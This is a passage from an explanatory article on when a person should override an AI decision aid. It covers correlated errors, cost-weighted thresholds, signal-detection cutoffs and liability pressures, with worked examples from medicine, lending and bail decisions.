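The first term is the error there would be if all the cues were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an expected error of 1/(*b* + *m*), and the AI alone, with the same background knowledge, has 1/(*b* + *n*).

For example, suppose that the background knowledge is worth ten cues, the person has seen ten, and the AI has seen five, including four of the person's ten. The person's expected error is 0.0500 without the AI, 0.0493 with perfect use of it, and 0.0528 with correlation neglect. Double counting raises the error about five times as much as the new information lowers it.

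More generally, seeing the AI's estimate makes this person worse whenever *n* is smaller than (*b* + *m*)(2λ − 1). That can happen only if the person already has more than half of the AI's cues. With *b* and *m* both at ten, the three patterns that Amin and colleagues describe look like this:

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (40%) | never | AI has up to 17 cues | above 17 |
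| Intermediate (60%) | AI has up to 4 cues | 4 to 12 | above 12 |
| High (80%) | AI has up to 10 cues | never | above 10 |

With low overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it adds is new. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a somewhat better one helps. With high overlap, the pair is never the best choice, so the person should work alone until the AI has more cues than the person, and then the AI should work alone.

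In every row, a strong enough AI does better without the person. Amin and colleagues attribute this entirely to correlation neglect, because a person who allowed for the overlap would always improve on the AI's estimate. They also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, if newer models draw more cues from the same accessible pool. A new kind of sensor or data would change the overlap.

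The model assumes that people ignore the overlap completely. Amin and colleagues cite experiments that found correlation neglect, including one with radiologists, but partial neglect would do less damage than the table implies.

### Combining two probabilities without a joint record

Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but in general there is no safe way to combine two good ones without knowing how their errors are related. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, and they assume that both parties are calibrated. This means, for example, that 80% of the cases to which a party gives an 80% chance have the condition.

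Any such rule will in some situations be right less often than the less accurate of the two parties, unless it always follows the same party. The one exception is that it may switch to the other party when that party is completely certain. Their proof constructs cases that defeat any given rule. Here is a small example of the kind, with 34 cases:

| Cases | Aid's probability | Person's probability | Condition |
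|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | absent |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | absent |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | present |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | present |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | present |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | present |

The person and the aid are both calibrated. Each gives 80% to 15 cases, of which 12 have the condition, and 40% to five cases, of which two have it. Each alone gets 29 of the 34 cases right by answering "present" above 50%. In six cases one gives 80% and the other 40%, and the condition is absent in all six. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% in those cases, so the answer is "present" and only 28 cases come out right. Following whoever is more confident also leads to "present" in those six. Anyone who had kept a joint record would know that 80% and 40% together always mean "absent", and would get all 34 right.

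The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It covers yes-or-no questions scored by the share of correct answers. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is safe if the score is squared error, and they leave open what happens with more than two possible answers. They also point out that the exception for certainty suggests a workable division of labour, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Calibrated confidence of 95% is not enough to justify an override, because accuracy may be quite different from 95% in the cases where the two parties disagree.

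Byun and Wilder reach a similar conclusion about numerical forecasts when the person doesn't know how good the aid is. If the person's and the aid's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the aid's forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. They can then shift their forecast slightly toward the aid's and be sure of doing better on average. As the correlation becomes more positive, this guarantee requires a better aid or a less accurate person.

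Prompting GPT-5 to argue against the obvious view of the social science experiments lowered the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it became slightly more useful as an aid because the combined error of model and people fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The correlation turned negative in only this one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task.

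A person and an aid can do better together than either does alone, which is called complementarity, even when their errors are positively correlated. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that this is possible even if both do worse on the same kind of case. But the person must find out which cases each handles better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* proposes building this information into the aid by calibrating it separately for each group of cases that the person can tell apart.

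An aid's answer can sometimes indicate whether to override it. Shi and colleagues asked which of several statements about a culture were true, and usually only one was. Consider the cases where either the people or Sonnet was right, but not both. When Sonnet marked several statements as true, the people were right in 96 of these cases and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked only one, the people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. A person could use this record to decide when to override Sonnet without knowing anything about the culture.

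Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals collect such a record before adopting a language model. Clinicians and the model diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often each is wrong alone and how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15, about twice the 7 expected if their errors were independent. The model is wrong in 43% of disagreements, close to the 44% expected with independent errors. But when the two agree, the chance that both are wrong is 1.7%, about double the 0.8% expected with independent errors.

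Shared errors are rare, so measuring them takes many cases. Suppose a hospital accepts a model only if an audit shows that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as expected by chance. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at these error rates, a person and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

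## How do the costs of each error move the override threshold?

The costs of a miss and a false alarm determine how likely the aid must be to be wrong before overriding it pays.

Let *p* be the posterior probability that the condition is present. Treating it as absent has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss), and treating it as present has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). It is therefore cheaper to act as if the condition is present when:

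*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm, the threshold probability of the condition is 1/(1 + *r*). That is 50% when the costs are equal, 9% when a miss is ten times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad. Equivalently, the rule is to act when *r* is greater than the odds against the condition.

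The override threshold depends on the aid's answer. If the aid answers "absent", it is wrong with probability *p*, and the person should override it when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). If it answers "present", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the person should override it only when 1 − *p* exceeds *r*/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 10, these thresholds are 9% and 91%. Someone who uses the same threshold for both answers is treating the two errors as equally bad.

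### Where the rule comes from, and what counts as a cost

In medicine the rule goes back to 1975. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* credits Pauker and Kassirer with first describing the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) set out the same rule for machine classifiers and pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

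Elkan's figures show how far the threshold can move with the size of the payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. If an aid answers "legitimate" for both and each has a 10% chance of fraud, a clerk should accept the answer for the $50 payment and override it for the $1,000 one.

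The cost of a miss is the difference in outcome between acting and not acting when the condition is present. In the treatment formula from *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), it is what a sick patient loses by going untreated. The cost of missing a deadly disease is therefore very low if no treatment helps. The price of treatment affects the costs of both errors. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, it reduces the benefit of treating the sick and adds to the loss from treating the healthy, and both effects raise the threshold for an expensive drug.

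Elkan warns that it is easy to mistakenly measure different costs from different baselines. In his loan example, a bank loses 5 by lending to someone who defaults and forgoes a profit of 1 by turning away a good customer. It should therefore refuse a loan when the chance of default is above 1/6. A bank that counted the profit twice, as a loss from refusing and as a gain from lending, would set the threshold at 2/7.

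### Four cost ratios in the 1% example

In the example with a base rate of 1%, the aid had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the person had rates of 80% and 20%. The odds against the condition are 2.75 to 1 if both answer "present", 44 to 1 if only the aid does, 223 to 1 if only the person does, and 3,564 to 1 if neither does. In each case, acting has the lower expected cost when the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm exceeds those odds. The table shows the best policy for each range of cost ratios and the errors it produces in 10,000 cases.

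| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best policy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.75 | Never act | 100 | 0 |
| 2.75 to 44 | Act only if both answer "present" | 28 | 198 |
| 44 to 223 | Follow the aid | 10 | 990 |
| 223 to 3,564 | Act if either answers "present" | 2 | 2,772 |
| Above 3,564 | Always act | 0 | 9,900 |

Below 44, the person should override every alarm that their own reading contradicts. Between 44 and 223, they should follow the aid whenever the two disagree. Above 223, they should accept its alarms but override its all-clear when they see the condition themselves.

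So a less accurate person can be right to override a more accurate aid. With *r* = 10, the total cost of errors is equivalent to 1,090 false alarms if the person always follows the aid, 2,180 if they work alone, and 478 if they veto only the aid's alarms they disagree with.

Even if half of all cases had the condition, the odds against it would be 9 to 4 when the person answers "present" and the aid answers "absent". The person should then override the aid if a miss costs more than 2.25 times as much as a false alarm, although the aid is right in 69% of these disagreements.

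### Why justified overrides can look like mistakes

Suppose a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, so the person overrides the aid's all-clear in all 1,790 cases where only they see the condition. They are wrong in 1,782 of those cases, and accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. But the total cost of errors falls by 37%, because the other eight overrides catch eight of the ten cases that the aid missed.

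*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a cutoff for detecting the AI's errors that is too lenient for the costs at stake.

Costs don't justify every pattern of overriding, though. In the 1% example, rejecting the aid's lone alarms makes sense only at cost ratios below 44, and rejecting its all-clears only at ratios above 223, so no single ratio justifies doing both. Someone who does both would need better evidence about particular cases, or costs that differ between cases.

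Differences in error costs are hard to tell from differences in skill, as a study of pneumonia diagnosis shows. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) analysed 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read without an AI aid for emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. X-rays usually went to whoever was on call, so radiologists at the same site saw similar patients. The study counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days.

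Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. If radiologists differed only in how they weighed the two errors, those who diagnosed more would have missed less. Analysts who assumed equal skill would have to conclude that diagnosing pneumonia, and so giving antibiotics, makes patients more likely to come back with it.

Chan and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which radiologists differ in both skill and costs. The average radiologist behaved as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies diagnosing pneumonia whenever its probability is above 13%. That threshold does not depend on skill, but the cutoff, the strength of evidence at which a radiologist reaches 13%, does. A skilled radiologist who sees only faint signs can often be confident that the probability is lower. A less skilled one cannot, and usually has to diagnose on weaker signs. (The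 relationship reverses at very low skill. Only about 5% of patients had pneumonia, so someone who learned nothing from the X-ray would never reach 13% and would diagnose nobody.)

Giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%, while giving them the same cost ratio would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and hardly affect miss rates. Chan and colleagues estimate that imposing a single cutoff would do more harm than good, since it would stop less skilled radiologists from allowing for their own uncertainty. These estimates depend on the model because doctors seldom learn whether a patient who received antibiotics had pneumonia. A radiologist who misjudges their own skill would also look the same in the data as one with unusual costs.

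People also give puzzling answers when asked for their threshold. De Rooij and colleagues report that the treatment threshold calculated from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment is 2% to 3%, which means that a miss is 32 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%, which implies a ratio between 1 and 4. They may feel worse about harm from a needless treatment than about harm from an untreated disease. In a survey of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including regret and the cost of treatment raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Whether to include regret is a moral question, and a patient might reasonably say that it should be left out.

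### When a further check pays

Seeking more evidence before deciding is often a third option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) allows for this by replacing the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

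A check is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected cost. Take a false alarm as the unit of cost, so that a miss costs *r*. Without a check, the person pays whichever is smaller, *pr* for treating the condition as absent or 1 − *p* for treating it as present. If the person acts on the result of a check with hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, the expected cost is:

*p*(1 − *H*)*r* + (1 − *p*)*F*

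A check is worth the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of errors, so the person should use it only if it costs no more than that. A perfect check prevents every error, so it is worth the entire expected cost of deciding without it.

In the 1% example, *p* is 2.2% when only the aid answers "present". A colleague with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, whose errors are independent of the user's and the aid's, could review these cases.

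| Cost of a miss | Best choice without a check | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost after a free check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Override | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 44 | Either | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 100 | Follow | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 300 | Follow | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

The colleague's check is most valuable at a ratio of 44, where following and overriding the aid are equally good. It has no value below a ratio of 4.9, where the person should override the aid even if the colleague sees the condition, or above 396, where the person should follow the aid even if the colleague doesn't see it.

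A check that could change the decision may still not be worth making. At a ratio of 10, the colleague's answer would decide the matter, but asking isn't worthwhile if it costs more than a tenth as much as a false alarm. De Rooij and colleagues express the same reservation about invasive tests and about clinics with few tests to spare.

### Paying to disagree

Overriding can take time, for example to write a justification, and the calculation should include that time. With *r* = 10, overriding an alarm that only the aid raised reduces the expected loss by 0.76 of a false alarm. If the time spent overriding is a greater loss than that, the person should follow the aid, even though the alarm is false 97.8% of the time. An organisation can improve these decisions by making overriding quicker.

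Blame falls on the person who decides and may not reflect any extra harm to anyone else. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The patient's injury was the same in every version of the case, but the jurors sided with the patient 56% of the time when AI wasn't mentioned, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it.

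The radiologist's workflow also affects how much blame they receive for dismissing a correct AI alert. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% held that a radiologist who dismissed a correct alert after one reading had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the alert. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and patients then undergo the extra scans.

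In the 1% example, suppose the true cost ratio is 10, but the person also expects to be blamed for any miss that the aid had flagged. If they dread the blame as much as 34 false alarms, a miss feels 44 times as bad as a false alarm. If they dread it any more than that, they accept every alarm that only the aid raised. This finds 18 more cases but adds 792 false alarms, or 44 for each extra case, which is too many when a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

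McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this kind of distortion with a judge who must release or jail a defendant. Jailing someone needlessly costs *c*₁, and releasing someone who then reoffends or fails to appear costs *c*₂. A judge with no other concerns jails when the probability of the bad outcome is above *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). But this judge also expects a penalty, Δ, for any mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation:

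- after a recommendation to jail, the threshold falls to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)
- after a recommendation to release, it rises to (*c*₁ + Δ)/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

If wrongly jailing a defendant costs 1 and wrongly releasing one costs 4, the undistorted threshold for jailing is a 20% risk. An added penalty of 5 for errors made by overriding the algorithm lowers the threshold to 10% after a "jail" recommendation and raises it to 60% after "release". The judge then follows a recommendation to jail a defendant with a 15% risk or release one with a 50% risk, but would override both without the penalty. These risks already account for the information in the recommendation, so the shift in threshold is entirely a distortion.

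McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never improves decisions, and that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. In their simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each receive a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half. With costs of 1 and 4, the average cost per defendant is 0.40 when the judge decides alone and 0.20 when the judge gets advice without any penalty.

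A penalty for wrongly overriding "jail" raises the cost to at most 0.225, so the advice is still well worth having. A penalty for wrongly overriding "release" does far more harm because it pushes the judge toward the costlier error. Once that penalty exceeds about 12, the judge would do better without the algorithm, and the cost can reach 0.60.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) propose giving the more distorting recommendation less often, or withholding advice in borderline cases so that people can use their own information. They tested related ideas in an online hiring task, where each participant made 25 decisions with one of several recommendation algorithms. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People using it did better than people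 without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone.

### When the aid was tuned to someone else's costs

A yes-or-no aid has a cost ratio built into its cutoff, even if its designer never thought about costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) makes the choice of ratio explicit for a system that helps allocate donated kidneys by estimating the probability that a kidney should stay in the allocation sequence. The paper compares seven cost ratios, which give thresholds from 10% to 91%. Its main results assume that wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence is half as bad as wrongly leaving it in, so a kidney stays in only if the estimated probability is at least 67%.

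Suppose a surgeon thinks that wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence is four times as bad as wrongly leaving it in. The surgeon should then leave a kidney in if the probability that it belongs there is above 20%. If the system estimates that probability at 50%, its verdict is to take the kidney out, and the surgeon should override the verdict even while agreeing with the estimate. A surgeon who sees only the verdict knows that the estimate is below the system's threshold of 67%, but not whether it is above 20%.

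A single user may need several thresholds. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians in South Africa decided whether to treat invented patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For inpatients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, their choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if the patient was stable. Any fixed cutoff between these figures would be wrong for some patients in one group or the other.

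Elkan therefore recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities and applying the costs afterwards. The user can then also correct for a different base rate. Suppose an aid was trained on data in which half the cases had the condition, and it gives a new case a 90% chance of having it, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the user's cases have the condition, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. That is just too low to act on if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but high enough if a miss is 20 times as bad.

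Reducing a graded result to a yes or a no can also make a check look less useful than it is. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the standard testing thresholds lead to too little testing when they use a fixed hit rate and false-alarm rate for a graded result. The best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and a doctor who can see the full result can adjust the cutoff accordingly.

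All of this requires roughly correct probabilities, and many classifiers give probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. If such a classifier still ranks cases in the right order, Elkan suggests finding the best cutoff by experiment. For example, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes trying each possible cutoff on past cases with known answers and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. A hospital could do this with its own costs and patients, but only if the aid's supplier lets it see the scores.

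## How should a person combine their own evidence with the aid's yes or no?

In the running example, the person's yes or no could not raise accuracy above the aid's 90%. But people usually have more information than their yes or no conveys. A radiologist may call two mammograms clear, one because it obviously is and the other after hesitating. If she overrides the aid only when her own evidence is strong enough, she and the aid together can be right more often than the aid alone.

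In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model for working out how strong a person's evidence has to be. They called it the contingent criterion model because the person's criterion, or cutoff, depends on the aid's answer. The aid answers first, which changes the probability that the condition is present, and the person adjusts their cutoff to this new base rate. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the model as the usual account of how people work with an aid that only answers yes or no.

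### From the aid's answer to a cutoff

Someone working alone, with equal costs for both errors, should answer "present" when the likelihood ratio of their evidence is greater than the odds against the condition. Signal detection theory calls this minimum likelihood ratio β:

β = [1 − p(signal)] / p(signal)

Here p(signal) is the base rate. Once the aid has answered, the person replaces it with the probability of the condition given that answer, as Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain:

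β = [1 − p(signal | answer)] / p(signal | answer)

Suppose that half of all cases have the condition and that the aid is right 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives. After "present", β is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The person should therefore agree with the aid unless their own evidence favours "absent" by more than 9 to 1. After "absent", β is 9.

The next step is to find where this likelihood ratio lies on the person's own scale of evidence. If the scale starts from the midpoint between the two bell curves, the "absent" curve peaks at −d′/2 and the "present" curve at +d′/2. At any point *x*, the "present" curve is e^(d′*x*) times as high as the "absent" curve. Setting this ratio equal to β gives the position of the cutoff in standard deviations:

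c = ln(β) / d′

A person with a high d′ moves their cutoff less, because each step along their scale of evidence changes the odds more.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* is the supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people fell well short of this ideal. It gives the hit rate and false-alarm rate that a person and an aid achieve together if the person always uses the best cutoff:

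joint hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c₁) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c₀)

joint false-alarm rate = F × Φ(−d′/2 − c₁) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₀)

H and F are the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is the person's sensitivity, and c₁ and c₀ are the person's cutoffs after the aid answers "present" and "absent". Φ, the inverse of z, turns a point on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. Each line averages over the cases where the aid answered "present" and those where it answered "absent".

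Someone who looks at the case before seeing the aid's answer can apply the same cutoffs, provided that the answer doesn't change what they think they saw.

### A worked case

Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard, since each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The aid had a d′ of 3 and no bias towards either colour, so it was right 93% of the time. Participants working alone called 82% of the orange images orange and 14% of the blue images orange, which gives a d′ of about 2.

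Suppose orange counts as "present", the two colours are equally common, and the two errors are equally bad. When the aid answers "orange", the odds are 14 to 1 that the image is orange, so the person should move their cutoff from 0 to −1.32. A typical blue image gives them evidence of −1, so they should override the aid only if the image looks bluer than that.

The table shows what happens over 10,000 images to a person with a d′ of exactly 2.

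| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 9,332 | 668 |
| Person's evidence leans towards the other colour | 1,481 | 562 |
| Evidence is strong enough to override the aid | 95 | 251 |

The person's own evidence contradicts the aid's answer in 2,043 cases, but they should override the aid in only 346 of them, or about one in six. In those 346 cases, overriding is right 73% of the time. Combining the person's evidence with the aid's answer in this way gives an accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 93.3% for the aid alone and 84.1% for the person alone, and a d′ of 3.27.

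Douer and Meyer propose measuring a person's causal responsibility by how much uncertainty about their action remains once the aid's answer is known. By this measure, the person in the worked case has 22% of the responsibility, even though they make the final decision on every image.

The same calculation applies to the running example. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an alarm system of this quality for inspecting products, half of which are faulty. Its red light means faulty and its green light means sound, and each is right 90% of the time. After a red light, an inspector who is right 80% of the time alone should move their cutoff to −1.31, and call the product sound only if their evidence is below that. A typical sound product gives evidence of −0.84, which is not low enough. In 100 cases, the inspector should override the aid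 in only 4.6 of the 26 disagreements, and they will be right in 3.2 of these. Their accuracy rises to 91.8%.

The same study also used a system whose lights were right only 70% of the time. After a red light from that system, the same inspector's cutoff should be −0.50. The inspector should then override the light if the product looks like a typical sound one, and joint accuracy is 82.7%.

With an even base rate and equal costs, a person should override the aid when their confidence in their own answer, judged without the aid, is higher than the aid's accuracy. An inspector who is right 80% of the time may still be 95% sure about a particular product, and if that confidence is justified, they should override an aid with *a* = 0.9.

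### Rare conditions and unequal costs

When one error is worse than the other, the person should apply the expected-cost rule to their own evidence by multiplying β by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In the table, the aid's d′ stays at 3 and the person's at 2, so the person's evidence is −1 in a typical absent case and +1 in a typical present case.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cutoff without the aid | Cutoff after "present" | Cutoff after "absent" |
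|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −1.32 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 10 | −1.15 | −2.47 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 3.62 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.15 | −0.17 | 2.46 |

In the third row, the person should accept "present" only if their own evidence is about as strong as in a typical present case, and almost no evidence would justify overriding "absent". In the second row, overriding "present" takes very strong evidence, but almost any leaning towards "present" is enough to override "absent".

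The two aided cutoffs are 2.64 standard deviations apart in every row. Meyer and Kuchar note that the best distance between them, measured in ln β, depends only on the quality of the aid. Changing the base rate or the costs moves both cutoffs by the same amount. A person who has learned how much weight to give an aid's answer can therefore keep that weight when the costs change, as long as the aid's own cutoff stays the same.

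### Simpler rules for settling a disagreement

Bartlett and McCarley compare the contingent cutoff with several other rules, some from research on pairs of people making decisions together. The table applies each rule to the worked case, with subscripts *p* for the person and *a* for the aid. Where the table gives a formula for the hit rate, replacing H with F gives the false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Formula | d′ | Accuracy |
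|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | H = (Hₚ + Hₐ) / 2 | 2.42 | 88.7% |
| Probability matching | H = *a*Hₐ + (1 − *a*)Hₚ | 2.91 | 92.7% |
| Best decides | d′ = the larger of d′ₚ and d′ₐ | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| "Present" if either answers "present" | H = 1 − (1 − Hₚ)(1 − Hₐ) | 3.09 | 88.7% |
| Contingent cutoff | as above | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| Uniform weighting | d′ = (d′ₚ + d′ₐ) / √2 | 3.54 | 96.1% |
| Optimal weighting | d′ = √(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ²) | 3.61 | 96.4% |

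The coin flip settles each disagreement at random, and "best decides" settles it in favour of the more accurate party.

Under probability matching, the person follows the aid in a share of disagreements equal to its accuracy, here 93%, and overrides it in the other 7%, chosen at random. Because the aid is right in 72% of disagreements, these random overrides reduce accuracy below the aid's own. The contingent cutoff leads to more overrides, in 17% of disagreements, but raises accuracy above the aid's because the person overrides where their own evidence is strongest.

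Answering "present" whenever either the person or the aid does is as accurate as flipping a coin when they disagree, but has a much higher d′. It finds 98.9% of present cases, with a 21.5% false-alarm rate. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this crude rule's expected loss is only about 2% higher than that of the contingent cutoff with its best settings, while the expected loss from always following the aid is more than twice as high. A hospital that cares mainly about misses could reasonably adopt the crude rule and spare its staff the calculation.

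### What a bare yes or no leaves out

The last two rules in the table need more than the aid's yes or no. They need the strength of its evidence.

The aid in the dot experiment scores images on its own scale, where a typical orange image gets +1.5 and a typical blue one gets −1.5. It answers "orange" for any value above 0. A value of 0.1 favours orange by only 1.35 to 1, while a value of 1.5 favours it by 90 to 1. A person who sees only the word "orange" has to treat both as 14 to 1, the average for that answer.

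If the person knew the aid's evidence *x* as well as their own evidence *y*, they could multiply the two likelihood ratios, e^(3*x*) and e^(2*y*). With an even base rate and equally serious errors, they should then answer "orange" whenever 3*x* + 2*y* is above zero. This optimal rule weights each party's evidence in proportion to its d′. If the aid's evidence is 0.1, the person should override "orange" once their own evidence falls below −0.15. If the aid's evidence is 1.5, they should override only below −2.25.

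The aid alone makes 6.7 errors in 100 cases. The contingent cutoff lowers this to 5.1, and optimal weighting lowers it to 3.6. Reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or no therefore loses about half of the improvement the person could have made.

Uniform weighting counts the person's and the aid's evidence equally. It does almost as well here, so the person doesn't need to know the exact weights. It fails when either the person or the aid is far better than the other. If the aid's d′ is 3, a person with a d′ below 1.24 would do better to ignore their own evidence than to weight it equally.

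Less information is lost when the weaker party gives the yes or no, because the stronger party's evidence is still used in full. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has a d′ of 3, the reverse of the worked case, the contingent cutoff gives a joint d′ of 3.41 and an accuracy of 95.6%.

Working out the joint d′ exactly takes several steps, so Meyer and Kuchar offer an approximation for a well-placed aid cutoff:

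d′ = √(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₚd′ₐ)

Without its last term, this is the formula for optimal weighting. The last term allows for the information lost in a yes-or-no answer. Meyer and Kuchar chose its size to fit values they had computed exactly, and the fit accounts for 99.7% of the variation in those values. The approximation gives 3.35 for both the worked case and the reverse case, because swapping the two d′ values leaves the formula unchanged. The exact figures are 3.27 and 3.41, respectively.

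In exact calculations, combining a person with an aid helps most when the two are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 1, together they can reach 1.3. If the person's d′ is 1 and the aid's is only 0.5, they can reach at most 1.08. If the aid's is 2, adding the person raises d′ only from 2 to 2.06, which may not be worth the person's time.

All these figures assume that the noise in the person's evidence is unrelated to the noise in the aid's, so Meyer and Kuchar expect the real benefits to be smaller. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives a formula for the best possible d′ of a group whose members' evidence is correlated. For two parties it reduces to:

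d′ = √[(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ² − 2ρd′ₚd′ₐ) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the aid's evidence and the person's among cases with the same true answer. If d′ is 3 for the aid and 2 for the person, optimal weighting gives a joint d′ of 3.61 when ρ is 0 and 3.06 when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is two-thirds, the joint d′ is 3, the same as the aid's alone. The person's evidence should then get no weight, even though the person working alone would be right 84% of the time.

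### Moving the cutoff too little or too far

Few people could calculate their ideal cutoff in the middle of a task, so it matters how much misplacing it reduces performance. Meyer and Kuchar computed the joint d′ of people who move their cutoffs too little or too far. A person who ignores the aid's answer performs as they would alone, and one who moves the cutoff extremely far in effect follows the aid. The person and aid together outperform the better of the two only when the cutoff moves by an amount within a limited range between these extremes.

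In the worked case, a person who moves the cutoff half as far as they should is 93.0% accurate, slightly worse than if they never overrode the aid. Moving it twice as far as they should gives 93.6%, slightly better than the aid alone. When the aid is more accurate than the person, overriding too often lowers accuracy more than overriding too rarely, and experiments with valid aids have generally found that people override too often.

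When the person is more accurate than the aid, the greater risk is moving the cutoff too far. With a d′ of 3 for the person and 2 for the aid, moving the cutoff half as far as it should go gives 95.1% accuracy, close to the best possible 95.6%. Moving it three times as far as it should go gives 90.9%, which is worse than the 93.3% the person would have scored alone. Someone unsure how much weight to give an aid should therefore err towards trusting whichever is more accurate, themselves or the aid.

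Another assumption of the model is that the aid's answer changes the person's cutoff but not their d′. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment suggesting that people may discriminate differently after an alert, perhaps because they examine the case more carefully. Suppose that in the worked case, the person looks more closely whenever the aid answers "orange", and this raises their d′ from 2 to 3. Their cutoff should then be −0.88 instead of −1.32. A typical blue image now gives evidence of −1.5, which is enough to justify overriding the aid. The person catches 73% of the aid's false "orange" answers instead of 38%.

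## How much should the aid's stated confidence count?

An aid that reports its confidence in each answer can supply some of the information that a bare yes or no leaves out. How much it supplies depends on whether its confidence is higher when the answer is right.

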